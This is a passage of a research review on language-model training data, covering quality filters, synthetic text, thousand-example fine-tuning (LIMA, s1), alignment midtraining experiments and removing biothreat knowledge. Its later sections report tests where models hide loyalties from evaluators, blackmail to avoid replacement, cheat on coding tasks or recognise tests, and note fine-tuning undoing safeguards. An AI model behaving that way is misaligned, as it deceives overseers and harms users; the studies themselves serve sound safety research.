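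Developers can also avoid a single cut-off by repeating good pages more often than mediocre ones, as Olmo 3's developers did. Repetition becomes useful only when good documents run short. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), which examines this approach, the researchers reduced trillions of tokens to billions and had enough good documents that using the best ones once each worked best.

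### The case for no filter

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ask which dataset would be best if compute were unlimited. They applied five filters to a 670-million-token sample of the DataComp-LM pool. The filters ranged from a check for common English words, which kept half the text, to DCLM-Baseline's full procedure, which kept 2.1%. They then trained larger and larger models for longer and longer.

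Models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training predicted new text better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. This held even though the test favoured clean text, since the new text came from three cleaned or synthetic datasets. A 15-million-parameter model did better with most of the filters than with none, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process junk separately from useful text, while a small one lacks the capacity to do so.

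They also deliberately added junk. Random strings did little harm to the larger models. Extra web pages with shuffled words eventually improved a 330-million-parameter model, perhaps because a shuffled page still shows which words occur together. Plausible falsehoods should do more damage, since a model trained on many pages saying Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. But in a small check of web pages on four academic subjects, pages that supported a correct answer were at least ten times as common as pages that contradicted it.

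This is consistent with the DataComp-LM results, which show what works best at a fixed and fairly small budget. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the entire 240-trillion-token pool would start to outperform training on data filtered by RefinedWeb's rules at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest current runs. With four passes over the pool, that budget would train a model of about 170 trillion parameters. Two projection methods gave similar answers, but both rely on samples of at most 10 billion tokens, and the full pool is 24,000 times larger. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important while computing is limited.

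### Writing new text from old

A developer can have a language model rewrite existing text or write new text based on it, instead of repeating good text or accepting worse text. But a strong model may add facts that weren't in the original. DataComp-LM's rules allow contestants to paraphrase pages with a model, but forbid them to use paraphrasing to add text the model has memorised. Similarly, GPT-3.5 wrote the textbooks used to train phi-1, so both their clear explanations and GPT-3.5's knowledge could have helped.

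Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, avoid the problem by using no outside model, so any gain must come from better use of the original text. They search the pretraining data for pairs of similar documents, such as a research paper and code that implements it. They then take a model already pretrained on the same data and train it further to write the second document of each pair from the first. Finally, they give this model documents from the dataset, have it write new ones, such as a blog post about a research paper, and train a fresh model on the real and synthetic text together.

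The smallest experiment trained 3-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each, with only 10 billion tokens of real text available. The baseline trained on the real text 20 times. The other model trained on 75 billion synthetic tokens once and the real text 12.5 times. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, 20 passes over the real text are worth 118 billion fresh tokens and 12.5 passes are worth 90 billion. The synthetic text therefore had to be worth only 37% as much per token as fresh text to make up the difference.

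The two larger experiments used 50 billion real tokens and a budget of one trillion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on six question-answering tests. The last column shows the gain when the model had far more real text (200 billion tokens in the first row and 482 billion in the others).

| Model and budget | Repeated text | Gain from synthetic text | Gain from more real text |
|---|---|---|---|
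| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 47.7% | +2.3 | +5.5 |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 55.4% | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 58.3% | +1.3 | +2.3 |

Synthetic text thus brought between 42% and 58% of the gain from more real text. The highest share depends on one test, WebQS, which accounts for nearly half of the 6-billion-parameter model's improvement. Without it, the share is about 50%. Synthetic text helped less with predicting unseen web pages. For the same model, it reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 29% as much as more real text did. The comparison trains each model on the same number of tokens but doesn't count the computation needed to produce the synthetic documents.

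Synthetic text can easily become repetitive. Gunasekar and colleagues warn that a model asked for coding textbooks or exercises will repeat the same concepts and solutions with minor changes, even if the instructions vary somewhat. They increased variety by specifying each textbook's topic and audience and restricting the function names in the exercises. Yang and colleagues get variety from the real documents they start with and from pairing a document with several others in training, so the model learns that many different texts can follow from it.

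Synthetic text may also be too narrow to use alone. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), phi-1.5 solved 34.1% of HumanEval problems without any web text, while a version also trained on filtered web text solved 41.4%. Yang and colleagues cite findings that text from a stronger model can be up to seven times as effective as real text, but that the model trained on it soon levels off near the stronger model's ability. Their own method doesn't use a stronger model, but it cannot add facts that the original documents lack.

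### What a quality filter may throw away

These experiments mostly measure how well models answer English benchmark questions or predict tidy English text. Choosing a filter by these measures can weaken other abilities. Li and colleagues, for example, attribute their models' weaker performance in code and mathematics to their focus on language understanding. The experiments also provide little evidence about how a finished assistant treats its users, and they don't test filters meant to make a model safer.

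A classifier that uses only words and word pairs can't distinguish bad writing from writing in another variety of English. A page in Scots might explain clearly how to repair a boiler, but it will probably score lower than a page in standard English because it shares fewer word pairs with the good examples, even though no one decided to exclude Scots. Pages expressing minority viewpoints may also score lower, because Reddit users' votes determined which forum answers became good examples, and wording typical of unpopular opinions is likely to be rare among them. These benchmark scores don't measure how much text of either kind the filter removes.

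Filtering could remove most of what a model would have learned about a dialect without lowering its CORE score. To detect this, a developer would have to count how much text from different communities passes the filter, and test the trained models in those communities' own language. Li and colleagues say it is important to extend their contest to fairness and to languages other than English.

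## Fine-tuning on a thousand chosen examples

If a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining, a developer might need only a few good examples to turn it into a useful assistant. Two studies tested this with exactly 1,000 examples each. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to answer everyday requests, and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained one to reason through competition problems. People wrote all of LIMA's examples, but a stronger language model wrote the reasoning in s1's, so any explanation of s1's results also has to account for what that model contributed.

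### LIMA: varied requests, one style

Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, wanted varied prompts with answers in a consistent style. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 50 examples from a collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 prompts and answers themselves. From Stack Exchange, they chose the highest-scoring questions across a range of subjects. They kept the top answer if it had a score of at least 10, was neither very short nor very long, and avoided the first person. The full set has about 750,000 tokens.

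LIMA is a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on the thousand chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. Crowd-workers compared its answers with those of other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 automatically generated examples.

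To find out why so few examples worked, Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on different sets of examples and had ChatGPT grade their helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, filtering for quality raised the average grade by half a point. Filtered Stack Exchange examples also worked better than wikiHow articles, which are less varied because they all answer "how to" questions, but the two sites differ in other ways too. Using up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples did not improve the results.

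That last result concerns adding more examples of the same kind, but adding a different kind helped a great deal. LIMA's training set contained no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and retrained it, it failed on one of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" explains its results with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style or format to use with people. If so, the model could already follow a conversation after pretraining, and the 30 dialogues taught it to use that ability.

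### Copying style without ability

Crowd-workers' preferences are weak evidence of a model's knowledge. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that training open models on the outputs of commercial assistants improved their style and their adherence to instructions, but did not close the gap in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. This fits the hypothesis well. Crowd-workers had trouble seeing the gap, so winning or tying 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 doesn't show that LIMA had nearly as much knowledge.

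The test prompts favoured LIMA too. Members of the research team wrote 230 of the 300, and 43 of a sample of 50 had a training example in a related format. LIMA failed on 12% of that sample. It failed on 20% of 20 prompts with no such example (the other seven from the sample and 13 more), though these numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. Its safety training consisted of 13 examples. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended a medicine and explained how to give it.

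Later research broadly supports the distinction between style and knowledge. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning mostly changes the probabilities of stylistic words, and that training a model on new facts at this stage makes it fabricate information more often.

### s1: a thousand hard problems

Reasoning is a harder test of the hypothesis, because solving an olympiad problem takes more than the right tone. Muennighoff, who had also led the study of repeated pretraining text, and his colleagues collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Most were mathematics problems, but others came from science olympiads, law school admission tests and Stanford's doctoral exams in probability. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model, generated a reasoning trace and an answer for each question.

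The team then cut the pool to 1,000 in three stages:

1. For quality, they removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581. They put 384 examples from sources they trusted straight into the final set.
2. For difficulty, they removed every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, could solve. This left 24,496.
3. For diversity, they repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question from it, strongly favouring long traces. The question with the longest trace had about a one in two chance of being picked, the next a one in four chance, and so on.

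They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the result, called s1K, for five passes. This took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The table compares s1K with other selections from the same pool. AIME is an American school competition with 30 questions a year, MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level science questions.

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
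|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| s1K | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

The randomly selected examples also included Gemini's traces, and training on them produced about 73% of s1K's gain on MATH500, 43% on AIME and 35% on GPQA. Careful selection accounted for the rest, which on AIME was four questions.

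The model trained on the full pool solved one more AIME question than the model trained on s1K, but training it took 394 processor-hours instead of 7. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that the extra data brought no substantial gain. But their 95% confidence interval for the difference on AIME runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the test could have missed a large benefit. The MATH500 result supports their conclusion more firmly, because its interval extends less than three points either way.

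### Making the model keep reasoning

At test time, the team controlled how long the model reasoned with a method called budget forcing. The model normally writes a special marker between its reasoning and its answer. The software can block this marker and add the word "Wait", which makes the model keep reasoning, or insert the marker early to cut the reasoning short. When asked how many r's are in "raspberry", the model first counted two. After "Wait" was added, it reread the question, recounted and got three.

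Blocking the marker repeatedly raised the AIME 2024 score from 50.0% to 56.7%, which amounts to two more correct answers. The gains levelled off at about six repetitions, and blocking the marker too often could make the model repeat itself in a loop. With budget forcing, s1 beat OpenAI's o1-preview on AIME (56.7% to 44.6%) and MATH500 (93.0% to 85.5%). It remained well behind on GPQA (59.6% to 73.3%), where knowledge of science matters more.

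### What the stronger model supplied

A week after releasing s1, the team replaced Gemini's traces with new ones from DeepSeek-R1 and kept the same 1,000 questions. The resulting model, s1.1, scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 26.7% for s1, a gain of seven questions out of 30 from changing only the traces. AIME 2025 is the better test because its questions appeared after the starting model's release. Budget forcing, which had helped s1, did not improve s1.1's AIME scores. The new traces may already have taught the model to check its work for long enough.

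The traces did not need to be right. A grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in s1K correct. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training one copy of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on Qwen3-8B solutions with right final answers and another on solutions with wrong ones. After 16 passes through the data, the copy trained on wrong solutions scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, and the copy trained on right solutions scored 37.3%. A wrong solution can still show how to divide up a problem, test an idea and backtrack. Wrong solutions also tend to come from harder problems, which may offset the harm they do.

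In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels by how well they were organised, explained and checked. Training on the best level instead of the worst raised AIME 2024 scores by about 15 points. Much of what a student model learns from a small set therefore seems to be a way of working, copied from the stronger model.

### What the starting model already had

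LIMO also provides the most direct evidence on the role of pretraining. Ye and colleagues reduced tens of millions of problems to 817 that strong models often failed to solve, and selected solutions from human experts and several models, including DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning on these examples raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on AIME 2024 from 16.5% to 57.1%. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has the same architecture and size but was pretrained on less mathematical text of lower quality, reached only 10.0% after the same fine-tuning. On MATH500, the Qwen2.5 model scored 94.8% and the Qwen1.5 model scored 60.4%.

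This is good evidence that the starting model matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because both models had already been post-trained as assistants, as had the starting model for s1. The starting score is also uncertain by several questions. The same Qwen2.5 model scored 26.7% on AIME 2024 in the s1 experiments, which took one answer per question, while Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 answers per question.

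Replications on smaller models have often failed. *BREAD* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on s1K, using traces from both Gemini and DeepSeek, and found that accuracy could fall. *Through the Valley* (2025) reports frequent, substantial declines in small models trained on 8,000 to 16,000 long traces, and attributes them to errors that build up as answers get longer. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), repetition caused over 60% of the wrong answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek's traces. Small models can evidently learn to produce long reasoning without being able to keep it coherent.

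Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn the hypothesis into something measurable. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model θ and a target score δ, as

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T.

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters, all compressed. Under the hypothesis, a short program is enough for many difficult tasks if the model is pretrained. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it.

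With a program of 545 bytes, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 72.2% on grade-school mathematics problems, although none of the pretrained models tested had scored above 30% without help. A program of 545 bytes is too short to teach a model arithmetic, so Olmo 3 must already have had the ability. Raising the score to 78.4% took 151 kilobytes, and far longer programs hardly improved on that. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, scores levelled off only at about 6 gigabytes.

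These curves help explain an old dispute. Critics, including Lambert, had objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond a few examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a small amount of information can produce good performance even if the best performance takes much more. But they decline to specify how short a program or how high a score the hypothesis requires, so no single result could refute it.

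### When more data keeps helping

A comparison between a small set and a large one can mislead if the model makes more passes over the small set. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo 3 for the same number of updates in every run. It averaged 39% on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA after 32 passes over 1,600 examples, but only 17% after one pass over 51,200. After the single pass, it finished only 24% of its answers, compared with 89% after 32 passes. The s1 experiment probably avoided this problem, because training on the full pool took 56 times as much computing as training on s1K, which suggests a similar number of passes.

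With the number of passes held at 16, the benefit of more data depended on the teacher. Going from 400 to 1,600 solutions by Qwen3-8B raised Olmo 3's average from 26.1% to 35.5%. With the same increase in solutions by the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the average went from 20.6% to 20.8%.

In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) challenge "less is more" on a larger scale. They used DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions from 13 fields, including medicine, law and engineering, to train Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Scores on mathematics and broad science tests kept rising from 1,000 examples to 500,000, even when the examples were chosen at random. They trained the models on every set for six to ten passes, so too few passes can't explain the result. Choosing difficult questions requiring varied strategies brought larger gains from the same number of examples, so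 selection remained useful as the data grew.

The breadth of subjects may explain part of the difference from s1, since a thousand examples cannot cover much of 13 fields. The student models were also much smaller. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) still concludes that the structure and quality of reasoning data matter more than the amount, and that adding data sometimes hurts.

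### Small sets and large-scale reinforcement learning

Ye and colleagues present LIMO as a more direct alternative to reinforcement learning, which they describe as a compute-heavy search for good reasoning traces. But some of LIMO's candidate solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, as did all of s1.1's traces, and DeepSeek had already done that search to train R1. A small dataset is valuable because it lets others reproduce the result with little compute, but it doesn't show that the search was unnecessary.

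R1 scored 70.0% on AIME 2025, 20 points above s1.1, but it is a far larger model, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap. A closer comparison is the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples. It scored 49.6% on AIME 2025, about the same as s1.1, which was fine-tuned on 1,000. On AIME 2024, s1.1 scored 56.7%. Muennighoff and colleagues list DeepSeek's Qwen model at 72.6% in one table and 58.3% in another, so the extra 799,000 examples added either about 16 points or less than 2.

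In *NaturalThoughts*, Li and colleagues also dispute the idea that fine-tuning only draws out existing abilities, arguing that a teacher model's reasoning traces can give a student model new ways of reasoning, which reinforcement learning can then explore. Developers now commonly use the two methods in sequence. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model trained on long reasoning traces before large-scale reinforcement learning, and *Ministral 3* (2026) uses the same order for models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning made the smallest Ministral verbose and repetitive, so its developers instead trained it to match a larger model's full set of token probabilities.

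### When a thousand examples are enough

The evidence suggests four conditions, each of which a developer can test:

1. **The starting model already succeeds sometimes.** Before fine-tuning, sample 64 answers to each test problem and record which problems it ever gets right. If the examples only draw out existing ability, nearly all the newly solved problems should come from this group. Many new successes outside it would mean that the traces had taught the model something.
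2. **The examples cover every kind of behaviour the developer wants.** Leave out one kind, such as dialogues, retrain the model and test it on that kind. A sharp drop means that the developer should look for other kinds that the set still lacks.
3. **The model can sustain the style it is copying.** Count how many answers it finishes without falling into repetition. If the share is low, more passes, shorter traces or a larger model may help more than new examples.
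4. **More examples no longer help.** Train on four times as many from the same source, with the same number of passes, and compare the scores. This needs a large test. If the models' errors are independent and both score around 50%, reliably detecting a difference of five points takes about 1,600 questions, and AIME has 30 a year.

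## Training on documents about how AI systems behave

A thousand examples can teach a base model to answer as an assistant, but by then it has learned from a great deal of text about what artificial assistants do. Much of this text is unflattering, including science fiction about computers that turn on their crews and research papers about how an AI system might deceive its developers. If a prompt identifies the model as an AI, the model might predict that it will behave in the same way. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment, a name from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner. "Misaligned" behaviour goes against what a system's developers and users want, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. If the hypothesis is right, developers could also improve a model's behaviour by adding text about well-behaved AI systems to its training data.

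Most developers shape a model's behaviour in post-training. An early exception came in 2023, when Tomek Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into pretraining. They labelled existing text with control sequences, which let a model learn from undesirable text without treating it as an example to follow. The more recent experiments instead change what the text says about AI.

### Four models and two sets of questions

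*Alignment Pretraining* presents what it calls the first controlled test of the hypothesis. Researchers led by the group Geodesic compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text from DataComp-LM, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The midtraining data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so that the models would know the format of the test. Only the text about AI differed:

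- The unfiltered model trained on whatever the web happened to contain.
- The filtered model trained on text from which a list of keywords had removed most mentions of AI.
- The third model trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave.
- The fourth trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well.

The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages, or 5.5 billion tokens in all. Training one model from start to finish cost about $35,000, and the team could not afford to repeat runs with different random seeds.

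To measure behaviour, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. Claude based 2,671 of the questions on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety. For each of these questions, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation makes the aligned choice, and about as many in which it makes the misaligned one. The documents, which included news reports, research papers and film summaries, also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents.

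The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any post-training, averaged over eight versions of the prompt.

| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

With two options, guessing gives 50%. The unfiltered model and the model trained on misaligned documents were both close to that, so these two results alone do not show that a model had learned to misbehave. Other versions of the unfiltered model provide better evidence. When the team added misaligned documents only in midtraining, the model chose the misaligned option for 67% of the article questions. It did so for 74% when they were added in an extra billion tokens of training at the very end.

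The aligned documents had a much larger effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. But those questions are fairly similar to the others, because Claude wrote both sets in the same format. In many of the published examples, the misaligned option ends with an excuse ("since this would...") and the aligned option mentions a drawback ("even though this might..."). A model could score well by learning to choose the option that mentions a drawback.

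The filter was also imprecise. It removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including any that mentioned OpenAI or the killer computer HAL 9000, and any that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous". Technical terms such as "machine learning" were among its most frequent triggers, so it removed neutral and favourable text about AI as well as unfavourable text. On personality tests, the model trained on the filtered data generally gave answers closer to chance than the other models did, as one would expect if it had learned little about how an AI behaves.

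The team also tried rewriting old novels to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. These stories reduced misaligned choices far less than the documents based on the test questions. They contain a lot of plot and scenery and rarely show an AI facing a high-stakes decision. A small model may be unable to generalize from a loyal companion in a story to refusing to copy itself to another server.

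### What remained after post-training

The team then post-trained every model in the same way, with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation on Olmo 3's data but no reinforcement learning. The next table shows the results on the article questions. For the last column, the system prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, with system prompt |
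|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Aligned documents in an extra billion tokens at the end | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Using the aligned documents only in midtraining took a tenth as many synthetic tokens. It kept about half of the improvement without a system prompt and about four fifths with one. Using them at the very end kept nearly all of the improvement. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model without repeating pretraining.

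Contrary to the hypothesis, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout chose the misaligned option less often after post-training than the unfiltered model did. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But a model given misaligned documents only in midtraining did worse than the unfiltered one, so timing must matter too. The researchers have no clear explanation for this.

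Results from other models also suggest that a low score on this test is a modest achievement. The ordinary 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which was trained on none of these documents, chose the misaligned option 15% of the time without a system prompt. Its predecessor, Olmo 2, chose it 8% of the time with the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, slightly better than the best of the four main models. GPT-5.2 chose it less than 1% of the time with a similar prompt. More capable models with fuller training can evidently identify the answer their developers want.

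Training on the aligned documents throughout lowered the average score on seven standard benchmarks of general ability from 49% to 45%, while adding them late in training lowered it to 47%. Most scores barely changed, but the score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, dropped from 66% to 55%. The misaligned documents lowered it to 54%, so the documents' moral content was probably not the cause. Each model was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

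Whether the effect lasts depends on later training. Further training on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions left the models' choices almost unchanged. But after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, all four models also began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The aligned documents did not consistently protect against it.

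### OpenAI's retest

The Geodesic models were too weak to be tested on long tasks that involve using tools. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, Korbak and a new group of colleagues tried the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They made three versions of a model that had finished ordinary pretraining. One trained on 230,000 of the aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misaligned ones. The third skipped this step. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training to see the effect of the documents alone. The three versions were about equally capable after training.

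On Geodesic's own questions, the version trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, especially on the textbook questions, and all three versions chose the aligned option much more often than Geodesic's models had.

The order did not hold in OpenAI's seven chat tests, which covered such things as compliance with its Model Spec, deception in real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a scenario in which the model could blackmail a person to avoid being replaced. On five of the tests, the versions trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same. The aligned documents gave better results on blackmail, and the misaligned ones on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both versions did at least as well as the third version on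 every test. The subject of the documents may therefore have mattered more than whether the AI in them behaved well. OpenAI suggests that either kind makes alignment more prominent to the model, but also that such documents may help a model recognise when it is being tested.

The documents made no reliable difference on tests of agents, which act through tools over many steps. Some tests measured covert rule-breaking. Others used coding problems with no honest solution, so a program could pass only by cheating. The version trained on aligned documents was the best of the three on two tests and the worst on another, and the averages did not differ significantly.

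### What could explain the difference

The experiments differed in almost every respect that might matter.

| | *Alignment Pretraining* | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained from scratch | A larger, more capable model, already pretrained |
| Synthetic documents | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 500 million late in training | 340 million tokens after pretraining |
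| Other text mixed in | Yes | None |
| Post-training | Imitation and preference pairs, with some safety examples | Imitation and reinforcement learning, with no safety examples |
| Reasoning before the answer | No | Yes |
| Tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, plus chat and agents |

Both studies used the two-option questions, and both found the expected order. The disappointing results come from tests that Geodesic did not run, so its models might have failed them too. The choice of test is therefore the simplest explanation for the difference between the studies' results. A model that has learned from thousands of news articles that an AI should report a security flaw can still cheat on a coding problem that resembles none of them.

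Reinforcement learning is another likely cause. In OpenAI's experiment, it generally improved behaviour on the chat tests, and its effect was larger than the documents' effect. The role of the missing safety training is harder to judge. Leaving it out makes the experiment cleaner, but almost every released assistant has such training, and OpenAI acknowledges that safety training could strengthen or weaken the effect of the documents. OpenAI also says that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents may need to come earlier in training. To separate these explanations, a developer would need to change one row of the table at a time and run the chat and agent tests on every model.

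### Later tests with other documents

Some of this work has since appeared, although with different documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit by picking the cheapest crew. Suppose two crews qualify. Crew A asks for 100 coins and has made ten voyages this year, while crew B asks for 150 and has made two. Dispatchers who follow the charter would pick B, and those who maximise profit would pick A.

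The researchers trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on these documents, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same crew. The examples taught the task but not the reason for the choice, which the models had to learn from the documents. When the motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had been trained on the profit documents.

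Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite having trained on 190 million tokens of documents. The second chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. In conversation, the first model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so a developer who only asked it about its principles would not have noticed the change.

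This result is relevant to the suggestion that OpenAI used too few documents. Across three models and document sets of one million to one billion tokens, a small change in the fine-tuning examples usually had a larger effect than a large change in the number of documents. Real post-training data come from many sources, so it would be surprising if fewer than 2% of the examples conflicted with a developer's intentions.

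The same study compared training methods on a single model, which neither of the earlier experiments had done. The charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when followed by supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning. When the model reasoned first, it often chose the cheapest crew even after its reasoning covered the charter's rules, sometimes word for word. These results support the idea that reinforcement learning weakened the effect in OpenAI's retest, though most come from a single run in a simple, artificial task.

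Documents were also a poor substitute for examples. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. For the other two, the documents raised the largest model's compliance from 19% to 53%, but some of those documents contained worked examples of the two clauses. Replacing these with general descriptions reduced the gain. In a second invented setting, a version of Python in which every line ends with two semicolons, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often after fine-tuning than before.

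A much smaller experiment points to the same conclusion. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. The initial gap may also overstate the benefit of the documents, because they contained about 27 times as many tokens on the subject as the answers did, and the same Gemini model wrote the documents and graded the test.

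Baines and colleagues cite other studies from 2026 with mixed results. In some of them, developers train on documents that explain a constitution or model spec. These documents give a model principles and reasons, whereas Geodesic's mostly describe what an AI did in one situation. OpenAI tested only documents like Geodesic's.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering had less effect than adding documents in Geodesic's experiment, but it has worked much better for a different purpose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to try to make open-weight models safer. Anyone can download such a model and train it further, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo a safeguard added in post-training, because the model still has the dangerous knowledge. They therefore tried to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge. Geodesic later used their unfiltered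 model as the starting point for its own.

This filter selected documents by subject, unlike the quality filters that developers apply to web text. A language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. The strict version of the filter dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. A milder version, used in midtraining, passed suspect documents to a small classifier and dropped only those it classified as being about the unwanted subjects. This reduced the share of midtraining documents removed to about 5%. The classifier used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

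O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46%, so the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' scores on subjects other than biology did not noticeably fall.

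The gap in knowledge was also hard to close with further training. The researchers fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier post-training safeguards had. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

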